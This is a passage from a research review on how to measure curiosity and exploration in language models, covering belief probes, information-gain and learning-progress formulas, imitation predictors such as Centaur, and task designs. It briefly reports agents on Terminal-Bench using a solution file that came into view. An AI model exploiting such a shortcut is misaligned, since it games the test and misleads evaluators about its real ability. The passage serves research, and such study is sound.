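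Many closed models don't expose token probabilities. If the interface can continue a transcript, the researcher can instead sample the next observation repeatedly and estimate each outcome's probability from how often it appears. With 100 samples, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, which is accurate enough for a lamp that lights about half the time. Estimates for rare events are much less reliable. An outcome with a probability of 1% will be missing from all 100 samples about 37% of the time, which makes its estimated surprise infinite. The sampling temperature must also be 1, because a lower setting makes the most likely outcome appear too often.

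### Asking the model

Any model can be asked to state its predictions, but these can differ from its token probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compared the two on tasks such as predicting the next word and concluded that prompting cannot replace measuring probabilities. One reason, given in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), is that answering a question about a prediction is an extra task, so a small model can fail it even when its probabilities are sensible.

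A choice formula needs the belief behind the model's action, which may not be the belief the model states. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two match using only the models' outputs. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a condition and, in a separate context window, what to do about the same patient. If the stated probability includes all the model's information about the condition, then among patients with the same stated probability, the model's decisions should be unrelated to who actually has it. The decisions were related to who had the condition, so the models had acted on information missing from their stated probabilities. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

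A model can also report a fact correctly and then act against it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, describe three cases in which gpt-oss-20b, moving around a small grid, correctly reported that a direction was blocked and went that way anyway. When they interrupted the model's reasoning and forced a choice, the probability of the move it eventually made was 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. A belief measured before the model starts to reason may therefore not be the one it acts on.

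Asking a model what it expects can also change its next choice. When a solution file came into view on Terminal-Bench, Engländer and colleagues had an automatic message ask the agent whether anything it had observed might be relevant. The share of runs in which the agent used the file rose from 37% to 53%. Asking for the chance of red before every press may likewise make a model pay more attention than it otherwise would. To prevent this, a researcher can copy the transcript, ask the question in the copy and then discard the copy. Yamin and colleagues used separate context windows for the same reason. This still doesn't show that the model held the belief before the question. For example, it may work out that D alternates only because the researcher asked about D.

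The answer to a single question can also depend on its wording. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) therefore gives a model many different prompts about each case and fits one hidden number per case. If that number predicts all the answers reasonably well, the model behaves as if it held a belief. If no number does, the researcher has no single belief to put into a curiosity formula.

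### From expectations to learning

Surprise needs only the prediction before a press. Information gain needs the change in beliefs that the press causes, and a language model has no list of possible odds to inspect. The researcher can instead write M questions about things the model has not observed, and record its predictions before and after an observation o:

gain(o) = (1/M) Σ KL(prediction after o ‖ prediction before o)

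KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the sum runs over the questions. Suppose one question is what D will do after its next red. The model gives blue a probability of 0.6 before an observation and 0.8 afterwards, so the gain on this question is 0.13 bits. The gain measures how much the prediction changed, even if it became less accurate. Learning progress instead compares the probabilities of the correct answer, so the model has improved by log₂(0.8/0.6) = 0.42 bits if the answer is blue and got worse by 1 bit if it is red. To estimate the expected gain before a press, the researcher can add each possible result to a separate copy of the transcript and average the resulting gains, weighted by the model's own probabilities for those results.

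The questions have to cover enough future presses to capture most of the information gain. For the counting player, one press of the untouched button C has an information gain of 0.28 bits. Its expected effect is only 0.08 bits on the prediction for the following press, but 0.22 bits on the joint prediction for the next ten. This figure approaches 0.28 as more presses are included.

Elmoznino and colleagues generalized this. One of their rewards compares predictions of all later observations with and without a given observation. Another is the one-step learning progress already described. They prove that, in expectation, the first is never more than the information gain and the second is never less, provided that the effect of an action doesn't depend on the current state. For C, with ten presses still to come, the first reward is 0.22 bits, the information gain is 0.28 bits and the learning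 progress is 0.42 bits.

The condition matters because an observation can improve the next prediction without teaching the player anything about the rule. Suppose a button repeats its last color 90% of the time, and the player already knows this. Seeing a press still improves the prediction of the next one by 0.21 bits on average. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that where random outcomes depend on the current state, no reward built from a finite number of such predictions equals the information gain in every environment. A game with rooms to walk through has this problem because each observation also reveals where the player is.

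They tested the rewards with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained from scratch for each environment. One transformer learned from random play to predict outcomes and was then frozen. A separate policy learned to choose actions that earned a reward computed from the frozen transformer's predictions. In one environment, the policy measured an unknown function at points of its choice, with heavy noise on some squares of a checkerboard. The policy rewarded for surprise went to the noisy squares and collected worse data than random choice would have. The other two rewards did about as well as training directly on the quality of the data. In Mastermind, the surprise reward was nearly optimal without noise but did worse than random choice when one peg color scrambled the answers.

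These predictors came close to ideal observers because they were trained on the right family of environments, which general language models were not. A Bayesian learner's average prediction does not change when it only imagines data. The counting player expects red from B with probability 1/2. An imagined red would raise this to 7/13 and an imagined blue would lower it to 6/13, so the average is still 1/2. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested language models for this property and found that it held for short imagined sequences, but that predictions drifted on longer ones. This drift is a problem because the longer sequences are needed to bring the estimate close to the full information gain.

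Prior knowledge can also be mistaken for learning. Before any play, the predictor in *WorldLLM* already had the right outcome among its top three in every test of picking up one object, in 82% of the tests of walking, and in none of the tests of growing things. If it had been measured only after exploration, this knowledge would have looked like a result of exploring. Measuring the model before its first action prevents this mistake. Comparing it with a control model that plays for equally long without receiving the relevant observations shows how much improvement comes merely from getting used to the format.

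### Fixed weights and learning progress

All of this assumes that a language model can learn while it plays, which its fixed weights might seem to rule out. Amayuelas and colleagues call what current agents do interaction-level exploration, because observations lengthen the text but leave the function from text to next-token probabilities unchanged. They contrast it with model-level adaptation, in which the predictive part of the system itself improves. Their standard for curiosity, outlined earlier, consists of four commitments, each with a test that requires no access to the system's internals:

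| Commitment | Behavioral test |
|---|---|
| C1, predict the environment | The system predicts the outcome before acting, and the researcher scores the prediction. |
| C2, update from interaction | After a controlled set of observations, error on held-out outcomes falls by more than in a control system that did not receive them. |
| C3, act to learn | Among actions of similar value for the task, the system prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when the researcher removes the intrinsic signal. |
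| C4, retain the improvement | Accuracy survives a reset of the context that keeps the system's stored memory, but not one that also wipes the memory. |

Removing the signal for C3 requires access to it, so for most language models only the first half of that test can be done from behavior alone.

One reply is that learning within the context window is predictive improvement. A model that has read ten alternating presses of D predicts the eleventh better than a model that has read none, because of what it has read. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this. They grant that learning in context can satisfy C1 and C2, and base their objection on C3 and C4.

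Given this concession, a system with fixed weights can have learning progress, because learning progress requires only that predictions improve. The counting player's formula never changes either, yet the estimate for A rises from 1/2 to 11/12 over ten reds. If a system with a fixed function could not learn, the ideal observer could not learn either.

C4 concerns how long the improvement lasts. An assistant that keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends fails C4, but it could pass if it wrote "D alternates" in a notes file and read the file next time. A drive in the minimal sense doesn't require this kind of memory.

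The question of a drive depends on the remaining test, C3. Amayuelas and colleagues correctly hold that learning in context doesn't by itself make a system choose actions for what they will teach it. They also claim that no change of prompt or sampling can close the gap, which is harder to defend for a network whose internal computations nobody has traced. Fixed weights don't rule out such choices in principle. Russo et al., in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, trained transformers to choose queries and name the correct hypothesis, and the trained networks gather evidence on new problems without any change to their weights. Those networks were trained specifically to do this, so the C3 test is still needed to find out whether a general language model has learned to do the same.

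### A system whose reward is explicit

Levy and colleagues wrote the reward into *WorldLLM*'s program, so it does not need to be inferred. Besides the predictor, the system has a second language model that proposes rules of the game in plain English and keeps those that make recent observations more probable. Reinforcement learning trains a small separate network to choose actions, using an intrinsic reward computed from the predictor's token probabilities. Amayuelas and colleagues cite the system as an example of all four commitments.

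Levy and colleagues compared a reward for surprise with a reward for a form of learning progress, the absolute change in the predictor's log-probability between successive sets of rules. They scored the predictor's performance across all of training, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement over having no rules. For growing plants, the predictor scored 0.62 with the surprise reward, 0.34 with random action and −0.07 with the learning progress reward. For growing large animals, the scores were 0.60, 0.40 and 0.08.

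Surprise scored better than learning progress, but the record of rewards and actions suggests that this result depends partly on the game's wording and on how progress was computed. The surprise reward led the network to the complicated events partly because this game happens to describe them at length. The learning-progress reward was noisy when computed one event at a time, and the network that followed it spent most of its moves walking around. When the researchers averaged progress over hand-made categories of events, the scores rose to 0.42 for plants and 0.49 for large animals.

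## Building predictors from human text and human behavior

An imitation predictor needs an estimate of what a person, or a character in a text, would do next, whereas a drive-based model needs an estimate of what the language model believes. Researchers can build an imitation predictor from word statistics, a base model, a model trained on laboratory data, or choices collected from new participants. These are all proxies for what the language model absorbed from human writing. If one predicts the language model's behavior badly, the proxy may be inaccurate and the language model may still be imitating.

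### Names and habits

The simplest predictor uses only the names of the options. It counts how often each name occurs in a large collection of text and assigns each option a probability proportional to its count. An association predictor instead counts how often a name appears near the words of the prompt, or right after the name of the previous choice.

If a model chooses buttons by word association, it should press red, then green, then blue, because English texts often list the colors in that order. A model that presses the buttons in this order may therefore be completing a familiar phrase. Researchers can rule out this explanation by giving the buttons arbitrary labels and reassigning them in each session. If the model keeps choosing the unpredictable button whatever its label, the labels don't explain its choice.

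Names matter more when the options are activities. In a list such as "read about octopuses", "sort invoices" and "count to a thousand", the names are nearly all the information the model has. People write about octopuses with far more enthusiasm than about invoices, so an association predictor may do well here.

A predictor can also use past choices without their results. Suppose a language model makes 20 presses on the three-button panel and switches buttons twice. A repetition predictor gives the previous button a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05. Its log-likelihood for the 19 presses after the first is −7.78, compared with −20.87 for guessing uniformly, even though it has no information about lamps or bells. But neither names nor repetition can explain why a model would keep pressing a button whose results vary and abandon one whose results never change.

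### A base model's probability for each option

A base model can use the whole history of a game to predict the next choice. The researcher writes the game as a transcript, stops just before a choice, such as after "She presses the", and reads the probability the model gives to each option's name. The best model to use is usually the one that developers trained further to make the assistant under study, since the assistant learned from the same text.

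An assistant would be a worse choice, because post-training seems to make models worse at predicting people. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict people's choices in several psychological tasks. When models continued a person's record in tasks with repeated gambles, the average penalty (−ln p per choice) was 0.93 for the base version of Qwen3-8B and 1.68 for a version that reasoned before answering. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) cite a separate finding that post-training reduces how well models match human behavior, across model families and sizes.

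The probabilities need some processing before they can serve as predictions. Suppose the buttons are red, blue and turquoise. The base model gives "red" a probability of 0.20 and "blue" 0.30. "Turquoise" takes two tokens, "tur" with a probability of 0.05 and "quoise" with 0.90 after it, so its probability is the product, 0.045. The other 0.455 goes to words that don't name a button. Dividing the three options' probabilities by their total, 0.545, gives red 37%, blue 55% and turquoise 8%.

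Turquoise may score low only because the word is rare, or because a longer label has more probabilities to multiply. A common correction for length averages the log-probabilities over the tokens. For turquoise, this gives the square root of 0.045, which is 0.21, and its share rises to 30%. But "quoise" was almost certain once "tur" had appeared, so the second token gives little information about the choice, and the correction is largely arbitrary.

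Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe a related problem in which different words for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. They adjust for this by dividing each option's probability by how likely that option already was in that kind of task. To apply this to the panel, the researcher deletes the record of presses, keeps the rest of the prompt and measures the probabilities again. If red now has a probability of 0.25, blue 0.20 and turquoise 0.027, dividing the original probabilities by these gives 0.80, 1.50 and 1.67, which rescale to 20%, 38% and 42%.

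| Correction | Red | Blue | Turquoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling only | 37% | 55% | 8% |
| Average over tokens | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Division by the probability without the history | 20% | 38% | 42% |

Turquoise is the least likely choice in one row and the most likely in another. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) studied questions with correct answers and found that such normalization can be ineffective or harmful for some models. When the aim is to predict choices, normalization can also do harm by removing a real cause of those choices. If the assistant has inherited a tendency to write "blue" more readily than "turquoise", a predictor that removes this preference will do worse. A compromise is to raise the history-free probability to a power between 0 and 1 before dividing by it, and to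 estimate the power from the data.

The order of the options in the prompt can also shift the probabilities. With three options, the researcher can measure the probabilities under all six possible orders and average the results. But if the assistant was given only one order, the predictor should use that order, since both may have the same bias.

A base model also spreads its probability over everything that different writers might put next, while an assistant often makes the same choice every time. Applying an inverse temperature of three, which means cubing the three original probabilities and rescaling them, changes the prediction from 37%, 55% and 8% to 23%, 77% and less than 1%. The curiosity formulas have a fitted inverse temperature, so the imitation predictor should have one too.

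### Whose behavior the model is imitating

"She presses the" could continue a story about almost anyone. A researcher can narrow down who "she" is by adding a sentence at the top of the transcript, and that sentence should match the kind of imitation being studied.

To predict typical people, the header might describe a paid volunteer in a psychology experiment. Many such volunteers would press each button a few times and then ask to leave. To predict a curious character, the header might describe an inventor who can't leave a strange machine alone and would presumably stay with the blue button much longer. These two predictions can differ more from each other than either does from a curiosity formula's prediction. The inventor is the fairer comparison for Cloos and colleagues' island agents that started with a description of themselves as curious.

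To get a prediction based on how AI systems appear in text, researchers would state in the header that an AI assistant is standing at the panel. Some robots in novels obey, some investigate and some seize control. More recent text also includes many real conversations with chatbots, in which the assistant tends to be methodical and to report what it has found. A base model trained on all this might predict that an AI would try every button once, in order, and write a summary. An assistant that did this would appear to be exploring systematically, although it might only be imitating the AI behavior in its training text.

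Marks and colleagues' persona view suggests that the AI header should predict best, but a single sentence may not be enough to evoke the specific Assistant character that post-training refined. The researcher could add the developer's published description of the assistant, or several sample conversations with it that don't involve buttons. The header must not include an instruction to explore, because the predictor would then contain the behavior it is meant to explain.

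### Centaur

Another approach is to train a language model directly on people's choices. The best-known result is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments, including gambling, memory and planning tasks, into plain English. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, and each transcript follows one participant through a whole session. In one example, the participant chooses repeatedly between slot machines labeled B and C, and the text records each press and the points it earned.

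Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Training left the original weights unchanged and adjusted only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training loss covered only the tokens that stood for people's choices, so Centaur learned to predict what participants did and was not trained to predict the instructions or the results.

The table gives the average penalty per choice (lower is better) in four tests. The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists had written for particular tasks.

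| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, a penalty of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 0.64, while Llama gave it about 0.56. The cognitive model is a weak baseline for the task with three machines. Binz and colleagues had taken its parameters from a task with two machines, and its penalty of 0.98 is barely better than the 1.10 for guessing among three options. Llama is a more useful baseline for an imitation predictor, and the extra training improved on it in every row.

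Centaur, which was trained only to predict people's choices, also explored when it played by itself. In the horizon task, a player makes four prescribed choices between two slot machines, then either one or six free choices. People tend to try the less familiar machine more often when they have six, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on this task, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. It earned an average reward of 54.12, compared with 52.78 for people, and had a similar preference for the less familiar machine.

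*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) also tested Centaur on the horizon task, but found its behavior less human-like. Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as a cognitive model did. When it played alone, however, it did not reproduce the difference in people's behavior between games with one free choice and games with six, and its choices did not improve over the session as people's did. Some of the disagreement may come from what each group measured, since a system could earn a human-like total and favor unfamiliar machines without adjusting to the number of choices left. That adjustment separates exploring for later benefit from a fixed preference for the unfamiliar, so Centaur's exploration may be only superficially human.

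### What Centaur's predictions rely on

In another test by Namazova and colleagues, one of two machines paid out 80% of the time for 50 trials and then 20% of the time. They scored predictors on choices from a simulated learner, which gradually moved to the other machine. Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama did. But when Centaur played alone, it adapted weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. A repetition predictor has the same weakness, because it is right on almost every trial except when the player switches machines.

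Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of Centaur's advantage to dependencies between one choice and the next. Centaur outperformed cognitive models even when the prompt contained no psychological task, but did poorly on other tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the choice history.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts in three ways for the four tasks where Centaur had done best. The first version removed the instructions, the second replaced them with an instruction to always answer J, and the third kept only the past choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks with the first two versions and on two tasks with the third. If it had followed the instruction in the second version, it would have answered J every time. But Centaur predicted people's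 choices best with the original prompt in every comparison, so it was using some of the information that the changes removed.

Oh and Gobet looked more closely at what such models rely on. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then kept the layout of the prompts while replacing the details of the stimuli and results with placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and pushed their performance below chance, so the sequence of choices and the layout cannot account for most of that performance. The result covers 27 experiments rather than four, so it is better evidence about such models in general. But Oh and Gobet tested their own models, and Centaur could still depend more on choice history in the tasks that the critics examined.

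A model with 0.6 billion parameters was enough to match Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. Unfamiliar experiments were much harder. On eighteen of them, only three of the fourteen trained models predicted people better than Qwen3-14B, the strongest base model in the study, which had no training on human choices. Larger models did better, so Centaur may transfer well, as its own tests suggest. But a panel of buttons with no score is quite unlike a gambling task where the participant tries to win points, so a researcher should check whether Centaur predicts people better than a plain base model on the panel before treating it as the stronger predictor.

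Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that language models without Centaur's training matched people about as well as Centaur did when given a description of a planning task. They argue that a match in behavior doesn't show a match in mechanism. Bowers and colleagues add in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur behaves implausibly under simple experimental changes or absurd instructions. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* mentions that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's.

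These objections are serious for explaining human thought but matter less here, because an imitation predictor doesn't have to work the way a person does. The reliance on choice history is the greater worry. If Centaur predicts a language model's presses well, its accuracy may come only from the model's tendency to repeat itself, which is visible in the transcript. Running Centaur again with the lamps and bells replaced by placeholders would show how much of the fit depends on what the buttons did.

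### Asking people to play

The most direct predictor is the share of people who press each button in the same game. It needs no assumption about how text turns into behavior. But it is difficult to use because hardly any two players have the same history of presses and results. Ten presses on three buttons allow 59,049 different sequences, before counting the different results.

One solution is to group histories by a summary, such as how often the player has pressed each button and what happened last. This is easy, but the summary may leave out the detail that mattered. A better solution is to show people the language model's own transcript up to a certain press and ask what they would press next, so that everyone chooses from the same history. With 50 people, a share of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If none of the 50 chooses red, the estimate should not be zero,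 because a single red press by the language model would then make the log-likelihood minus infinity. Adding one imaginary press of each button gives red a probability of 1/53, or about 2%.

People who read a transcript don't have to wait for the lamps, so they may be less bored than people who played. Players are also likely to forget early presses, which remain in a language model's context. Showing players the whole record on screen reduces this difference in memory.

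An average over people also hides how individuals behave. Psych-101 doesn't identify the same person across experiments, so Asano and colleagues collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people who each did several of twelve tasks. They trained a model, Cross-Centaur, to predict a person's choices in one task from their record in another. For gambling tasks, its average penalty was 0.79 when the earlier record came from a different category of task, such as a game about sharing money, compared with 0.83 for Centaur. Cross-Centaur's advantage over other models shrank when they scrambled which record belonged to which person, so something about individuals carries over between tasks. A language model that consistently imitated one person could therefore also explore in a stable style across games.

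Even perfect data on human behavior would not predict a language model perfectly, because the model learned from what people write, which is not always what they do. Writers may leave out dull actions and record the interesting ones. In Molinaro and colleagues' potion task, for example, some language models kept repeating one recipe, and a base model might have predicted their behavior better than the human participants' choices would.

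### Whether models ask what people ask

Questions offer another way to compare curiosity in people and models. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) collected questions posted on Yahoo! Answers by people in 18 countries. They then told six language models to write questions on the same 16 topics as if they came from each country. On family and relationships, someone in Canada had asked "Why are children these days not playing together outdoors?" Llama-3-8B, in the role of a Canadian, wrote "How to navigate the complexities of blended families and step-parenting?"

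People's questions were more ambiguous and linked ideas more closely, while the models' questions were more open-ended. The models also differed less from country to country, with a standard deviation of 0.029 compared with 0.079 for people. The models then ranked the topics by how interesting people in each country would find them. The rank correlation between these rankings and the number of questions people had posted ranged from 0.17 for Llama-3-8B to −0.29 for GPT-4o, and five of the six correlations were negative.

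The gap isn't a reliable measure of how much the models' curiosity differs from people's, because the people wanted answers, whereas the models were responding to a request for questions. Post counts may also reflect what people need help with more than what fascinates them. The results do show that telling a model whom to imitate doesn't guarantee an accurate imitation. Further training on questions written by people closed up to half of the gap, so at least some of the gap came from how the models had been trained or prompted.

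*What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that assistants asked in ordinary conversations. It separated questions that explore a subject, such as "What assumptions are you making?", from requests for task details and offers to continue. In four collections of conversations, including one in which human volunteers wrote the assistant's replies, 17–28% of the questions were exploratory. The collections differ in users and topics, so this is only weak evidence that models and people ask such questions equally often in the assistant's role. Exploratory questions were most common in conversations about research, reasoning and study, so an imitation predictor given only the topic of a conversation would predict some of them.

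### When the proxy fails

People often show curiosity in what they write and do, so a predictor that imitates them well will reproduce information seeking even without a term for it. On the four-button panel from earlier, where nobody had yet pressed C, the information-gain formula gave C a probability of about 50%. Suppose 60% of people would press C at that point, and a language model does press it. The log-likelihood of that press is then higher under a predictor built from people's choices than under information gain, by ln(0.60/0.50) = 0.18. A word-frequency predictor that finds all four letters equally common gives C 25%, so its log-likelihood is 0.69 lower than information gain's.

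Over twenty similar presses, information gain would lose to the human predictor by 3.6 and beat the word-frequency predictor by 13.9. A paper that compared information gain only with the word-frequency predictor could report that curiosity had decisively beaten imitation, even though that predictor only counts letters.

The best protection is to test each imitation predictor on people first. If it can't predict what people do on the panel, its failure to predict a language model is not evidence about whether that model imitates people. Oh and Gobet recommend using models trained on human choices to estimate a noise ceiling, the best score anyone could expect given that people are partly unpredictable. They trust the estimate only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. On a new panel, the researcher would need to collect human choices to measure how close a predictor comes to the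 ceiling. There is no such recorded population for imitation of a curious character or of an AI in text, so the researcher can only try several headers and base models and report how much the answer changes.

If people are driven by curiosity, it affects their choices, and therefore any predictor built from those choices. When a predictor that closely matches human choices also predicts a language model's choices, this shows that the model behaves as people do, but not whether it is copying them or is driven by something similar to what drives them.

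The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy drew a related contrast in 2023 between imitation and innovation. They described language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people already know, whereas children explore the world to find out what is true. In one of their tests, participants had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object most closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base that can be traced. Children and adults mostly chose the teapot, and the language models of the time chose it less often.

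The teapot test works well for ruling out a predictor based on word association, which would choose the ruler, but less well for ruling out richer kinds of imitation. Text describes resourceful people who trace around cups and plates, and a base model that has learned how such people solve problems could choose the teapot without having read about one used this way. Gopnik and colleagues use "imitation" more narrowly, to mean passing on existing knowledge.

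## Choosing tasks on which the curiosity accounts disagree

A researcher can rank curiosity formulas only on choices to which they assign different probabilities, and early in almost any task the formulas agree. Suppose a player has pressed three of four buttons once each. If the player counts colors and starts from a uniform prior, the untouched button has an expected surprise of 1 bit, compared with 0.92 for each of the others. Its expected information gain is 0.28 bits, compared with 0.20, and its novelty is 4 bits, compared with 1.68. All three formulas rank the untouched button first, so seeing a language model press it does not help the researcher choose between them. In gambling tasks, a model might also choose an untried machine because it could pay better.

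The agreement can continue long after the player has tried every option. Gruaz and colleagues sent an agent through environments of 100 states for 10,000 random steps and calculated each intrinsic reward at every step. While the agent was still learning, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87. Both are high when an action is unfamiliar or its result is random, and low when the action is familiar and reliable. Novelty's correlations with them were below 0.5.

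To separate the formulas, a task needs options that are high on one quantity and low on the others. For example, a panel could have three new buttons. Button E lights red at random half the time, and the player has pressed it 40 times and seen 20 reds. Button F has lit red on each of four presses. The player has never pressed button G but has read a trusted notice that it always lights red. The table gives the values in bits.

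| Formula | E, random and familiar | F, still being learned | G, new but fully known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Novelty of the button | 0.16 | 3.38 | 7.08 |

Each formula now ranks a different button first. The buttons differ only slightly in information gain, so the information-gain formula needs a high inverse temperature to predict F with any confidence. Players who choose freely may never reach a position like this one, so the designer has to build it into the task.

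### Generating environments

Gruaz and colleagues wrote a program that generates environments with such contrasts. It starts with a maze of single states joined by corridors, then turns some randomly chosen states into rooms, which are small grids of connected states. Each room has one of four types. A sink room has many one-way paths leading into it, so it is easy to enter and hard to escape. A source room has many one-way paths leading out to distant states. In a stochastic room, an action can lead to a random neighboring state. A neutral room has no special property. States can also represent things other than places, such as a stage in someone's career or the set of objects a player has collected in a game.

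The researcher sets the number of states, how often the maze branches, the number and size of the rooms, their types, and the strength of each type's special property. The program then generates random environments from those settings. It doesn't search for the environment on which the formulas disagree most, so the researcher has to simulate an agent for each formula under several settings and keep the settings under which the agents behave differently.

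In environments with only neutral rooms, agents seeking novelty, surprise or information gain discovered new states at very similar rates. Their rates differed when the environment had a sink room with 50 extra paths into it. Agents seeking surprise or information gain tried every available action, and many of those actions returned them to the sink. Novelty-seeking agents headed for rarely visited states and discovered new states fastest.

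The shape of the maze could reverse the agents' ranking. Gruaz and colleagues varied the branching rate from 0, where the states form a straight line, to 1, where they form a tree. Novelty-seeking agents were among the best at discovering states on the line and among the worst in the tree. They missed parallel branches because they sometimes took a known path to a rarely visited state instead of trying an unknown action.

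Mixed environments, which had one room of each type, separated the accounts most clearly. Each room contained 16 of the 100 states, so an agent that visited all states equally often would spend 16% of its time in each room. Novelty-seeking agents soon came close to this. Once they had learned enough about the environment, surprise-seeking agents spent a large share of their time in the stochastic room. Agents seeking information gain explored every region before drifting towards random choice. Empowerment-seeking agents kept to places they knew and usually stayed in the sink.

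Agents that chose at random also spent most of their time in the sink, so time there is poor evidence for any formula. An agent seeking information gain can end up in the sink too, after it has finished learning. Early in the session, surprise and information gain both attract an agent to the stochastic room, so visits there don't distinguish the two. The researcher therefore has to track how the time in each room changes over the session.

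These agents had perfect memory and planned with a full model of what they had seen, so the curiosity accounts may be harder to tell apart in players who forget. Gruaz and colleagues also did not simulate learning progress, the formula that did well in two of the human experiments described below.

### Learning progress in a choice of activities

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) built a task around an activity that nobody could learn. Their 382 online participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked, then saw whether they were right. The monsters came from four families. In the easiest, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. The next family also varied in an irrelevant feature, and the hardest learnable family had a rule that combined two features. In the fourth, preferences were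 random. Participants made 15 compulsory guesses for each family, then chose which family to guess about on each of 250 further trials. They earned $1 however well they did.

The competing formulas used two quantities, both calculated from a participant's last 15 guesses in a family. Competence was the number of correct guesses, and learning progress was the difference in competence between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. A softmax that used both quantities fitted better than one that used either alone. Its average AIC, a score that penalizes poor fit and extra parameters, was 492, compared with 693 for choosing families at random. It therefore typically assigned a probability of about 0.38 to the family a participant chose, compared with 0.25 for random choice.

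The combined formula had the best score for over 70% of participants. Its average margin over each person's next-best formula was about 22 points, which over 250 choices is only about 5% more probability per choice. The average weight on learning progress was close to zero, at 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both, so many participants probably had negative weights. The fits are good evidence that people's choices depended on learning progress, but weaker evidence that most people sought it.

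Ten and colleagues left novelty out of their main comparison because novelty in this task depends only on how often the participant has already chosen a family. A novelty term would predict choices from earlier choices, which captures a habit of staying or switching without explaining it. Competence and learning progress remained important when they added a familiarity term. They did not test information gain, surprise or empowerment.

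In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) used a simpler game with no right or wrong answers. Their 55 participants played with three characters that hid behind a long hedge. Players clicked where they expected a character to reappear, then saw where it did. One character's positions varied widely around an average that rarely changed, another's stayed close to an average that often jumped, and the third was in between. Players could switch characters at any time and earned nothing for good guesses. The average game lasted 74 trials.

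The researchers compared learning progress with novelty and random switching, and analyzed separately when players left a character and which one they chose next. They defined progress as the fall in prediction error from one trial to the next, using a simulated learner fitted to the players' guesses. Players tended to leave when progress was low, and a one-standard-deviation increase in progress multiplied the odds of leaving by 0.88. Novelty had no significant effect on leaving. When players chose between the other two characters, a one-standard-deviation difference in novelty multiplied the odds by 2.39, and the same difference in expected learning progress multiplied them by 1.27. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on.

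Novelty therefore had the larger effect on where players went next. But Poli and colleagues measured it by how often a player had already seen a character, which is the circular measure that Ten and colleagues avoided. A player who took turns with the three characters would also tend to pick the one they had seen least. The result for learning progress doesn't have this problem, though the effect is modest.

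### A region of random outcomes

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested novelty against surprise and information gain in a much larger environment. Participants moved between pictures by clicking one of three disks below each picture. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, and wrong turns led to two trap pictures. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to a region of 50 more pictures. Within that region, two disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the path. To make sure everyone saw the region, the researchers assigned it to whichever disk a participant clicked first at the fourth picture.

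Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the environment was set up so that each participant would in practice find the same goal every time. The value of that goal differed between participants. After the first success, participants who had found 2 francs had good reason to keep looking, while those who had found 4 francs had none.

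In *Supplementary materials to “Novelty as a drive of human exploration”*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues checked that this environment separates the formulas by simulating 500 agents for each, with no money at the goals. In the first episode, agents seeking information gain needed a median of 57 actions to reach the goal, compared with 68 for novelty, 74 for surprise and 236 for random choice. All three kinds of curious agent learned to avoid the traps and moved towards the random region, so a single episode would barely distinguish them.

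Over the next four episodes, agents seeking information gain spent less and less time in the random region, while those seeking novelty or surprise spent more. By the fifth episode, more than half of the surprise-seeking agents failed to get out within 3,000 actions. A task may therefore need several episodes in the same environment to distinguish the formulas.

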